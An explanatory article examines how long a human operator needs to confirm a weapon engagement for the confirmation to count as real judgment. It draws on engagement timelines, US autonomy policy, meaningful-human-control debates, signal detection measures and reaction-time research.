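# How many seconds a human needs to decide whether to fire a weapon

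## From warning to shot: the steps that take time

For about half a century, armed forces have used machines that can select and shoot at targets, mostly to defend ships and bases against aircraft and missiles. As these machines have spread to other kinds of fighting, governments and campaigners have looked for ways to keep people in control of them. Many of their proposals require a person to confirm each shot, but that requirement leaves open how long the person gets. A sailor with two minutes can study a radar track, try the radio and ask a colleague, while one with two seconds has time only to press a button. How many seconds does a person need for the confirmation to be a judgment, meaning a decision that would have been different if the evidence about the target had been different?

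An engagement is the sequence from detecting a possible target to firing at it or holding fire. Machines do some of the steps and people do others, and the person who confirms the shot has whatever time the other steps leave.

### One engagement, step by step

A single echo on a warship's radar could come from a bird or a wave, so the ship's computer waits for several more and checks that they fit one moving object. It then joins them into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, height and heading. The crew can't start deciding whether to fire until the track exists.

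The next step is identification, which means deciding what the object is and whether it is hostile, friendly or civilian. The crew can compare the track with known airline routes, call the aircraft by radio and listen for the radar it is using. They can also send an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder, so a missing reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Identification therefore needs verification, which means checking the crew's or a machine's identification against further evidence. Then comes the choice to fire or hold. If the choice is to fire, someone assigns a weapon and gives the launch command.

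Software helps with the later steps. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, reviewed the programs that rank threats and match weapons to them. These programs start from aircraft that another system has already labelled hostile, near hostile or unknown, so a wrong label carries over into the ranking. The ranking depends on capability and intent. Capability is fairly easy to assess from the aircraft's weapons, its distance and the size of its formation. Intent is harder, because an operator has to infer it from speed, heading, height, manoeuvres and radar emissions, and the relevant evidence may be scattered over a wide area and a long period. Roux and van Vuuren say that assessing intent is often very subjective. It is also the riskiest assessment to rush, because an airliner and an attacker can fly the same heading.

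On an American warship with the Aegis combat system, which links the ship's radar to its missiles, the work happens in a room called the combat information center. An identification supervisor labels the radar tracks. An anti-air warfare coordinator runs the defence against aircraft and missiles, and a tactical action officer oversees the whole fight for the captain. The captain has the authority to fire and can delegate it. A missile system supervisor then carries out the launch. Other navies use different titles, but most divide the work similarly.

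A ground unit is smaller and more spread out. In a battery of Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defence missile, a tactical control officer and an assistant sit at two consoles in a truck-mounted cabin. A tactical director at battalion level watches several batteries at once and can order or forbid an engagement. In the generic ground unit that Roux and van Vuuren describe, a fire control operator ranks threats and assigns weapons with the help of software. The operator protects several places, which may be far apart, whereas a ship's system often protects only the ship. Naval defence is simpler to automate, and Roux and van Vuuren report that navies often run their systems fully automatically when the main danger is a weapon launched from a distance.

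In both settings a decision passes through several people. Each handover means speaking, hearing and acknowledging, and the target keeps moving all the while.

### Time available and time needed

Time available is the number of seconds between the first usable warning and the last moment at which firing still works. It depends mostly on the target's speed and the distance at which the defender detects it. Time needed is the number of seconds a person takes to reach a decision with a stated accuracy. It depends on the person's training and tiredness, and on how confusing the evidence is. The accuracy has to be stated because anybody can decide in one second if mistakes don't matter.

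The time a crew needs to decide whether to fire does not tend to match the time it has. A crew that is unsure of an identification needs longer, but the missile will still arrive at the same time.

Suppose an anti-ship missile flies 5 metres above the waves at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, towards a ship whose radar sits 15 metres above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile from the radar until it is about 25 km away. This distance comes from the usual approximation for the radar horizon, 4.12 × (√15 + √5), which takes heights in metres and gives a result in kilometres. The missile covers 25 km in about 83 seconds.

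The crew does not get 83 seconds. The figures below are illustrative round numbers, chosen to show the arithmetic, and describe no real system:

- forming a track: 10 seconds
- closest distance at which the ship can safely destroy the missile: 3 km
- average speed of the ship's interceptor: 600 metres per second, so 5 seconds of flight to reach 3 km
- relaying reports and orders among the crew: 10 seconds

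The missile reaches the 3 km mark after 73 seconds. The interceptor must leave 5 seconds earlier, so the last useful launch comes 68 seconds after detection. The first usable warning, a formed track, came at 10 seconds, which makes the time available 58 seconds. Relaying uses up 10 of those and leaves 48 for identification, verification and the fire-or-hold choice together. With R for the detection range, d for the closest safe distance, v for the missile's speed and u for the interceptor's, the sum is:

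time left for a person = (R − d)/v − d/u − track time − relay time

Forty-eight seconds may sound comfortable, but the figure is fragile.

| Case (illustrative) | Missile would arrive after | Last useful launch | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, first seen at 25 km | 83 s | 68 s | 48 s |
| Same missile, but the crew wants time for a second shot | 83 s | 38 s | 18 s |
| 600 m/s, first seen at 25 km | 42 s | 32 s | 12 s |
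| 300 m/s, first seen at 12.5 km | 42 s | 27 s | 7 s |

Doubling the missile's speed halves the warning but cuts the time a person has to decide by three quarters, because forming a track and passing on orders take as long as before. The second row reflects ordinary caution. Interceptors can miss, so a careful crew wants the first one to meet the missile at, say, 9 km, which leaves 15 seconds to notice a miss and fire again. Allowing for that second shot gives the decision-maker 30 fewer seconds.

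The steps can overlap, so the subtraction is too strict in treating them as a sequence. Roux and van Vuuren discuss the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making from the American fighter pilot John Boyd, and stress that several such loops run at once. A good crew starts identifying an object while its track is still rough, which saves some seconds. Several unknown objects at once slow the crew down, because the same few people must divide their attention among them. People also take longer to decide when they have several poor plans than when they have one workable plan and need only decide whether to carry it out, as they turn from looking for the best chance of success to looking for the smallest risk.

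Not every engagement is like a missile attack on a ship. For a drone flying at 50 metres per second, the same formula gives the person almost seven minutes. In a planned strike on a ground target there may be no incoming weapon at all, and commanders largely choose their own pace. They have been choosing to move faster. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn, at a congressional hearing in September 2026, cited Ukraine as a place where AI had cut decisions from hours to minutes. A short deadline puts the same pressure on the person at the console whether it comes from physics or from a preferred tempo, but commanders can change the tempo by changing their orders.

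### In the loop and on the loop

If the crew doesn't decide in time, the outcome depends on how they have set up the weapon. It waits for approval when set up with a human in the loop, whereas with a human on the loop it fires unless someone stops it.

Suppose the ship's computer recommends firing at the track in the example, and the operator has 10 seconds to answer. This interval between the machine's recommendation and the deadline for the operator's answer is called the confirmation window. If the operator hesitates until the window closes, a ship with a human in the loop holds fire, and if the object was a missile, it hits. With a human on the loop, the ship shoots, and if the object was an airliner, people on board die. Requiring human confirmation therefore makes missed threats the default error when time runs out, which is a large part of why it appeals to people worried about civilians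 and why it endangers people on the ship.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The match is loose because an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, so a single human choice can cover several shots.

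Whether a person must approve each shot often depends more on settings and orders than on hardware. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range, can all engage under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Just Security describes a drone that can also act alone but is used with more human control. The American company Anduril markets this drone, the Altius, as having an operator on the loop. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

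### What the rules require

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over regulating autonomous weapons in 2013. The phrase spread through the talks that states began the next year under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) credits the idea of human control with moving those talks away from defining the technology and towards the part people play in using force. Many rival wordings appeared, such as "appropriate", "sufficient" or "adequate" levels of human judgment, involvement or supervision. In 2019 the states' expert group affirmed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. The group also conceded that the type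 and degree of human involvement still needed clarifying.

The American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), specifies no number of seconds. It requires controls that a trained operator can readily understand and clear feedback on what the system is doing. It also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within a timeframe that fits the commander's and operator's intentions, or else to stop or request further input. That provision limits how long the weapon may continue but sets no minimum time for a person to decide.

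The directive doesn't require a human in the loop either. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made that point about the 2012 version, and it holds for the later one. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against time-critical attacks are exempt from this review if they select and engage only objects, not people, but the general requirement for appropriate judgment still applies to them. The policy thus deals with very short deadlines by sorting weapons into categories, without addressing what the supervisor could decide in the time available.

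Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, the US mission to the UN explained that the appropriate level varies with the circumstances. Just Security lists the time available to engage as one of the factors. But if less time makes less judgment appropriate, no confirmation window is too short to comply.

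Both the American and the international texts faced pressure to change in 2026. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews. Two weeks after that deadline Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's rule, and on 23 September Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, described its senior review as a current requirement. The 2023 wording therefore seems to have stayed in force past the deadline, though the Pentagon may have replaced it since or issued a replacement without publishing it. Just Security reported in July 2026 that states in the UN negotiations had still been discussing draft text in 2025 and disagreed over definitions. That report does not show whether the wording changed in 2026.

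The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft defines this as human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, manual control as a fail-safe and records of how the system chose its targets. None of these requirements sets a minimum time. In its April 2026 paper, ARI asked Congress for a minimum of five seconds.

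## What separates a judgment from a reflexive button press

Two operators may each take five seconds to answer, one checking the target and the other waiting for the time to pass. Both comply with a five-second minimum, and their presses look the same in the log. Measuring how long a judgment takes requires a way to tell which operator made one.

Suppose an operator approves firing at a track that is diving towards the ship and hasn't answered an IFF query. If she would have held fire on seeing a track that climbed steadily along an airline route, her decision depended on the evidence and was therefore a judgment.

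A single press rarely shows whether the operator used judgment or pressed reflexively, because nobody can rerun a real engagement with different evidence. The definition of a reflexive press therefore refers to a pattern across many presses. It is a confirmation that an operator gives at about the same rate whether the machine's recommendation is right or wrong, even though the operator could have told the two apart using evidence within reach. Speed is not part of the definition, so an operator who stares at the screen for a minute and then approves whatever is on it is also pressing reflexively.

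### What writers on human control ask of the operator

Pressing a button has long been the standard example of control that isn't real. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) quotes Article 36's description of a person "simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer". In *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (2022), Kakko imagines someone in a box who answers yes or no to suggestions on a screen and has no reason to doubt them. ARI describes an officer who authorises a strike while the system logs her approval, and calls her a human in the loop "in name only". It is harder to say what these people would have to do differently.

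The roboticist Noel Sharkey, then chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, tried to do so in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person picks which to attack.
3. A program picks the target and a person has to approve it first.
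4. A program picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program picks the target and attacks with no person involved.

Level 3 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 4 to a human on the loop. Sharkey accepts level 1, accepts level 2 if the operator has the time and attention to deliberate, and rejects the rest. He objects to level 3 because of automation bias, in which people come to trust the machine's answer and stop looking for information that contradicts it. He adds that the short veto period at level 4 leaves no time for doubt, and that an attack that goes ahead by default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

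This rests on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. When people think automatically, they settle on one interpretation of a scene, assume intentions that fit it and overlook missing evidence. They may mistake rakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or assume a man firing a gun is hostile when he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Deliberate thinking can catch such mistakes, but it needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it.

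Sharkey concludes that an operator must be fully aware of the target area when the attack starts, notice any change since the attack was planned, take an active part in it, and be able to abort it quickly. The operator must also have enough time to deliberate about what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack may harm.

He names no number of seconds that would make level 3 acceptable. Taken at face value, his guidelines rule out the confirm button no matter how long the operator has to decide. But he rejects it because of a tendency that experimenters have observed in people, and that tendency can vary with the screen, the training and the time available. If operators at level 3 reliably refused wrong recommendations, his objection would be much weaker.

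Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start instead from the reasons for wanting a person there at all, and derive three roles:

- **Fail-safe actor:** the person stops a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians or doing excessive damage.
- **Accountability attractor:** the person's part in the decision is large enough for a court to hold someone responsible for a crime.
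- **Moral agency enactor:** a moral agent, and not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives.

They use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale and apply it less strictly. Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions. Approval at level 3 could be enough where planners have already chosen the target, or where no civilians are present, as on the high seas. A veto alone could be enough for systems such as Phalanx when they defend only against shells and missiles. Level 5 would remain prohibited.

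### Which of these need time during the engagement

A commander planning a strike can weigh its necessity and likely side effects the day before. In that case, Amoroso and Tamburrini ask the operator only to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The operator can't do this check earlier, because a bus may park beside the target in the meantime. Sharkey's means of aborting is designed in advance, but using it also takes seconds.

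Of the three roles, the fail-safe one depends most directly on time, since the operator has to spot the mistake while the attack can still be stopped. Moral agency can rest with whoever chose the target earlier. Accountability depends on time indirectly, because a criminal court has to establish intent or knowledge, and an operator who had no chance to learn what the target was can raise that as a defense.

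In a footnote to their 2019 report, Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that defensive fire against a sudden attack may have to come faster than a human can react. They suggest that the display could help, for example by using colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles. Even when there is no time to decide whether to fire, a person can still have decided to switch the system on in that place and with those settings.

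The exception covers only objects with nobody on board, but finding out whether anybody is on board is part of the identification that the operator has no time to make. A commander far from any air route can settle the question beforehand, which is much harder near an airport. When an unexpected track appears there, nobody has deliberated about it in advance, so the whole judgment has to happen during the engagement.

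### A test that can be measured

An auditor would struggle to observe "active participation". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether people supervise a civilian AI system effectively. One is a checklist that covers whether the person has been trained and whether there is a stop button. The other is an experiment in which people supervise the system and the tester counts how many of its errors they catch. The checklist is cheaper, but a supervisor can satisfy every item on it and still catch no errors. The experiment is closer to how the European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) defines effective oversight, which requires the person's involvement to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

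For a confirm button, the experiment comes down to whether the operator's answer depends on the evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing oversight with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise. Its central measure is discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(approval rate for right recommendations) − z(approval rate for wrong recommendations)

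The z of a rate is the point on a bell curve with that share of the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the curve lies to the left of the middle, so a rate of 50% has a z of 0. A rate of 84% has a z of about 1, 98% about 2, and 16% about −1.

The formula uses a simple model of the operator. Each target gives her an impression of how hostile it is. Her impressions of real threats form one bell curve, and her impressions of everything else form another of the same width, lower on the scale and partly overlapping the first. She approves when an impression passes some threshold. The distance between the two curves' centers is d′, which is zero if she can't tell threats from other targets.

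Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations to fire, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and three operators go through them.

| Operator | Right ones approved (of 90) | Wrong ones approved (of 10) | Correct answers (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 88 | 9 | 89 | 0.7 |
| C | 85 | 2 | 93 | 2.4 |

Operator B approved 97.8% of right recommendations and 90% of wrong ones. The corresponding z values are 2.01 and 1.28, so d′, the difference between them, is 0.73. Operator C approved 94.4% and 20%, which gives a d′ of 1.59 − (−0.84) = 2.43. If right and wrong recommendations were equally common and the operators had no bias toward approving or rejecting, a d′ of 0.7 would mean about 64% correct answers and a d′ of 2.4 about 89%.

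Counting correct answers hides most of the difference between judgment and reflex. Operator A presses the button reflexively and still gets 90 out of 100, because the machine is right 90 times. B gets 89, because B stops one wrong shot but refuses to fire at two real threats. C gets 93, only three more than A, but lets through two wrong shots instead of ten.

Any such test is unreliable when it includes only a few wrong recommendations. An operator who refused three of the 100 recommendations at random would refuse at least one of the ten wrong ones about 27% of the time, so B's score is weak evidence of any judgment. Because a good machine rarely errs, testers have to plant wrong recommendations in exercises, and they need many more than ten.

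Operator A's score also needs care because the z of 100% is infinite, so the formula breaks down, although equal rates plainly mean a d′ of zero. Researchers usually avoid infinite values by adding half a case to each count of approvals and one to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did when measuring how well people told AI teammates from human ones. With 90 cases of one kind and 10 of the other, this correction would give A a d′ of 0.85, which is higher than B's uncorrected score.

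The threshold is distinct from d′, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for measuring them separately. If C hears that an airliner is due, she may become more cautious and approve only 70 of the 90 right recommendations and one in twenty of the wrong ones. Her d′ is still about 2.4, so she can't tell targets apart any better than before. She lets fewer wrong shots through, but her ship is more likely to be hit.

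People can be poor at telling good AI advice from bad. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These average rates give a d′ of about 0.4. The figure doesn't predict how a missile crew would do, because none of the tasks involved weapons and the rates exclude every case in which person and AI agreed from the start. The result does show that people can discriminate poorly without rubber-stamping the AI's advice, since these participants mostly kept their first answers.

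A tester can measure how d′ changes with time by giving the same operators comparable cases with confirmation windows of, say, 60, 10 and 5 seconds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists too little presentation time among the reasons supervisors miss signs of trouble, and accuracy generally falls as people have to answer sooner. A minimum-time rule would be set at the shortest window at which d′ stays acceptable. Because d′ is a continuous scale, somebody still has to decide what counts as acceptable, and that depends on how much harm a wrong shot and a missed threat would each do.

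### Hard cases

A judgment can take much longer than the confirmation window. For example, two operators might each press the button two seconds after the recommendation appears. The first has followed the track for a minute, tried the radio and watched the aircraft turn towards the ship. The second looked up when the alarm sounded. The first operator can be making a judgment, because seeing something different during that minute would have led to a different answer, and the two seconds only had to cover a last look and the press. The second might be judging too, if an expert could recognise something in the picture at a glance, but only a test could establish that.

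Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, go further and count some split-second reactions as real decisions. Their example is a supervisor who hits the stop button when a factory robot is about to injure a worker, though they admit that one could also call this an instinctive jolt. The example applies poorly to weapons. The supervisor can reasonably react to the slightest sign of danger because a needless stop only loses the factory some production, whereas a needless shot can kill everyone on an airliner.

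Suppose an operator spends four minutes on a vehicle that the intelligence file lists as a rocket launcher. She compares images, considers the nearby houses and approves the strike, but the file has mixed up two vehicles and the target is a water truck. She would have refused had the file been correct, so she made a judgment, though a wrong one. Over many such cases her d′ would be zero, because nothing in front of her separates launchers from mislabelled trucks. For this reason, a press counts as reflexive only if the operator could have told the two apart from the evidence within reach. A tester who finds a low d′ should give the operator more time with the same evidence, and then better evidence in the same time. If only the better evidence raises d′, a longer window will not fix the problem.

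In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) examine the extreme case, in which everything the operator knows comes from the machine. They built a mathematical model of how much the human contributes to the outcome. In the model, the human's share is often low, even when the person has major functions to perform.

More time also doesn't help an operator who knows a recommendation is wrong but isn't in practice free to refuse it. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, describes an operator who is insubordinate if she acts too slowly and breaks the conventions of war if she doesn't consider carefully enough. If she approves everything, her presses have a d′ of zero. But suppose a tester asks her to label each target privately before she presses, and the labels score 2.4. She has then identified the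 targets well, but the pressure on her has kept her identifications from affecting the decision to fire. To act on them, she needs protection when she refuses.

### Moral reflection and responsibility

Scoring an operator requires cases with a known right answer. Whoever runs an exercise knows whether a simulated track is an airliner. But under the law of war, attackers must also answer the kind of question that has no known right answer, such as whether destroying a rocket launcher justifies the likely deaths of four people in the house next door. Langer, Lazar and Baum report the same difficulty with fairness in civilian systems, where people disagree about the correct answer.

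Some philosophers think that killing requires more than applying the law correctly, even where the law is clear. Susanne Burri has argued that a robot which attacks according to its algorithms is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces decisions about taking or sparing life to "verifications of legitimacy". The measure d′ captures only verification, so a soldier who recognises a lawful target and spares him out of pity gets a lower score, just as if she had failed to recognise him.

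*Robots and respect*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that the rule against attacking civilians rests partly on respect for enemies' humanity, and that autonomous weapons fail to show this respect. He grants that the strongest form of the argument requires seeing the robot itself as the killer. That is hard to maintain when a person made a judgment and fired, but easier when she pressed the button reflexively, because she added nothing to the machine's choice.

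A score also doesn't settle who should answer for a wrong shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss the fear of a "responsibility gap", in which weapons do harm for which nobody is responsible. Douer and Meyer note that operators may also bear full legal responsibility for outcomes they barely influenced, and borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in that position. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries more about commanders, who may use the machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. A commander who sets a two-second confirmation window has usually had much longer to consider that choice. If operators tested with that window score close to zero, the result helps the operator's defence and counts against whoever chose the window.

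## How accuracy falls when people must answer sooner

A person can press a button in response to a light in about a fifth of a second. Psychologists call this simple reaction time, and the Victorian scientist Francis Galton was the first to measure it. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) puts his figure for young people below 190 milliseconds. *The Victorians were still faster than us* (Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy, 2015) raises it to about 208 milliseconds, because Galton kept only the fastest of three attempts. Modern laboratories often report slower times, partly because computers add delays. By any of these figures, a two-second confirmation window is roughly ten times as long as a person needs to press the button.

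Picking the right button out of several takes longer. In 1885 a German researcher, Merkel, had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the finger that matched a numeral, with Arabic numerals for the right hand and Roman ones for the left. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, Hick later found in Merkel's data, and in his own, that response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Hyman repeated the experiments, and the result became the Hick-Hyman law. Its usual modern form is:

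T = T₀ + a log₂ N

N is the number of options, T₀ is the time taken to see the signal and move the finger, and a is the time that each doubling of the options adds. With invented values of 0.2 seconds for T₀ and 0.15 seconds for a, a response takes 0.35 seconds with two options, 0.5 with four and 0.65 with eight. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* cites measured times of the same order for four options, with averages of 0.56 and 0.73 seconds in two large samples of middle-aged people.

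Hick's law, which says that people take longer to respond when they have more options, matters less for trained crews. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites research in which the number of options made no difference to well-trained people. Part of the effect also comes from familiarity, because each signal appears more often when there are fewer options. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) kept the frequency of some signals the same regardless of the number of options, and about two-thirds of the effect disappeared for those signals. An operator deciding whether to fire or hold also has only two options.

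### The speed-accuracy curve

The signals in Merkel's experiment, such as a 4 on a screen, were easy to identify. For an operator, identifying the signal is usually the hard part, and when the evidence is unclear, people become more accurate the longer they look. In 1911 Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and sorted the answers by speed. Accuracy varied with speed in an orderly way, as Heitz recounts in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (2014).

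Experimenters can trace the whole relationship by controlling when people answer. They show a target, sound a tone after an interval that they vary, and count only the answers that come within about 0.3 seconds of the tone. For each interval they work out d′, the measure of how well the answers separate two kinds of case. The results are commonly described by a curve that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits to Wickelgren:

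d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that

- **t** is the time from the target's appearance to the answer.
- **δ** (delta) is a dead time, during which nothing about the target can yet affect the answer.
- **λ** (lambda) is the ceiling, the d′ that the person would reach with unlimited time. It depends on the person's skill and on the evidence, so an operator whose intelligence file has mixed up two vehicles may have a λ of zero.
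- **β** (beta) is the rate at which d′ climbs towards the ceiling. Clear evidence makes it high and confusing evidence makes it low.

The table uses invented values of 3 for λ, 0.5 per second for β and 0.4 seconds for δ. The last column is for a case where half of the targets are hostile and the person has no bias towards either answer.

| Time to answer | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0 | 50% |
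| 1 s | 0.8 | 65% |
| 2 s | 1.7 | 80% |
| 5 s | 2.7 | 91% |
| 10 s | 3.0 | 93% |

The gap between d′ and its ceiling halves with every additional 1.4 seconds people have to answer. Extending the time from one second to two therefore raises d′ by 0.9, while extending it from five to ten raises it by only 0.3.

On this curve, an answer given in under 0.4 seconds can't depend on the target at all. After that, accuracy rises gradually, so anyone who wants to set a minimum time has to choose an accuracy first. With these values, a d′ of 2 takes 2.6 seconds, 2.5 takes 4.0 seconds and 2.9 takes 7.2 seconds, and d′ never exceeds 3 however long the person has.

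The time needed also depends on the target. If the evidence is more confusing and β drops to 0.1, d′ is only 1.1 after five seconds and takes more than 11 seconds to reach 2.

Accuracy probably rises gradually with time because the brain gathers evidence in small, noisy samples and settles on an answer once the running total reaches a threshold. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a similar procedure for problems such as factory inspection, where an inspector tests items one by one and stops once the batch looks clearly good or bad. A person in a hurry lowers the threshold, which saves time but makes a short run of misleading samples more likely to determine the answer.

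Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, apply a model of this kind, the drift diffusion model, to shooting. The model has a separate parameter for the starting point, so someone who expects an enemy can be modeled as starting closer to the "shoot" threshold and needing less evidence to reach it.

### Fast guesses

Under enough time pressure, people make fast guesses, meaning they answer as soon as a target appears, or even earlier, without using any information about it.

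Ratcliff and Kang (2021) found many guesses when they reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people judged the tilt of a striped patch under five levels of time pressure. Under the greatest pressure, answers given in less than 0.3 seconds were right 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Using a model, Ratcliff and Kang estimated that about 74% of answers were guesses at that level, 20% at the next and none at the three lowest. All but one participant gave some answers 0.03 seconds after the patch appeared. Nobody reacts that quickly, so they must have started to press before they saw it.

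In an early theory, Ollman proposed that every answer is either a fast guess or fully informed, and that people trade accuracy for speed by guessing more often. Yellott tested this with a simple colour task and found support for it. Swensson then used a harder task, in which people compared the lengths of two tilted rectangles. Heitz reports that accuracy still depended on response time after Swensson had set aside the likely guesses. People can evidently guess on some trials and decide on limited evidence on others.

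This difference matters when testing operators because they can get the same overall score in different ways. An operator who guesses on half of the tracks and gets 95% of the others right would score the same as one who studies every track and gets 72% or 73% right. Unless the first operator waited before guessing, their response times would probably fall into two clusters, as some people's did in the striped-patch experiment, and a log of button presses would show this.

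Fast guesses can also sometimes earn people the most reward per unit of time when one kind of target is more common than the other, according to an analysis by Simen and colleagues that Ratcliff and Kang cite. An operator whose machine is right nine times out of ten is in a similar position, but the rare mistakes may kill people.

### Deciding to shoot in under a second

Psychologists have studied hurried shooting decisions mostly with the first-person shooter task. A computer shows neighbourhood scenes until a person appears holding an object. The participant presses one button to shoot if the object is a gun and another to hold fire if it is something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet.

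Most of these studies test for racial bias, but they also show the effect of a slightly longer deadline. According to Pleskac and colleagues, participants with 0.63 seconds to answer tend to shoot more unarmed Black targets than unarmed white ones. With 0.85 seconds, the bias tends to appear in response times instead of errors. Participants are quicker to shoot armed targets who are Black than those who are white, and slower to hold fire on unarmed targets who are Black.

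The drift diffusion model helps explain this. People with a tight deadline decide on less evidence, so they have less to outweigh whatever they expected or misread at the start. The pattern is not fully reliable. In Pleskac and colleagues' four data sets, the bias showed mainly in response times in one, mainly in errors in two, and weakly in both in the fourth.

A crew that has just heard an attack warning also has an expectation, this time about aircraft rather than people. These experiments don't measure how strong that expectation would be, but the same reasoning suggests that a crew with very little time to decide would mostly fail to correct it.

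### When most targets are hostile

If nearly every target is hostile, firing becomes a habit. Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, tested 20 American infantrymen with live ammunition. Silhouettes popped up 25, 50 or 100 metres away for 0.6 seconds. Four out of five had two white lines forming a T, which meant the soldiers should shoot. On the rest, one of the lines was slanted.

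The soldiers fired on about 40% of the silhouettes they should have spared. The rate was 32% after they had watched a documentary about trains and 48% after 49 minutes of a tiring computer task. They failed to fire on only about 7% of the hostile silhouettes. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 2.0 when rested and 1.5 when tired, so the soldiers could tell the two kinds apart fairly well, but they still shot many of the wrong ones. Their aim was no worse when they were tired, so a marksmanship test alone would not have revealed the problem.

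Head and colleagues think that repeated firing makes the movement hard to stop. In such tasks people often see that they should hold fire, but their finger is already moving. Better evidence would do little to prevent this error, because they have already identified the target correctly. A slower way of responding might help. Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016), in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, mention experiments in which people had to move a mouse pointer to the target before clicking, which slowed them down and reduced their errors. A console that requires two separate actions to fire may give its operator the same chance to stop.

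In their own experiment, Wilson and colleagues gave students a go/no-go task. A picture of one of two military robots appeared every 1.15 seconds, and the students had to press a key for one robot and do nothing for the other. The robot that required a key press appeared in 50%, 65%, 80% or 95% of the pictures, and the students knew the percentage in advance. As it rose, they answered faster and pressed the key by mistake more often. At 95%, they held back only about 30% of the times they should have.

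The errors rose more steeply at the higher shares. Wilson and colleagues suspect a threshold between 65% and 80%, but they also found a strong straight-line trend and call for more research. An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, with actors playing friends and foes, is consistent with a threshold. Participants wrongly shot friends about as often when 50% of the people were foes as when 11% were, but much more often when 89% were.

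One explanation, which Wilson and colleagues take from a computer model by Peebles and Bothell, is that people switch between two strategies. A person using "encode and click" responds to anything that appears, while one using "encode and check" first verifies what it is. When 95% of the pictures call for a press, clicking without checking is right 19 times out of 20, and checking mostly just slows the response.

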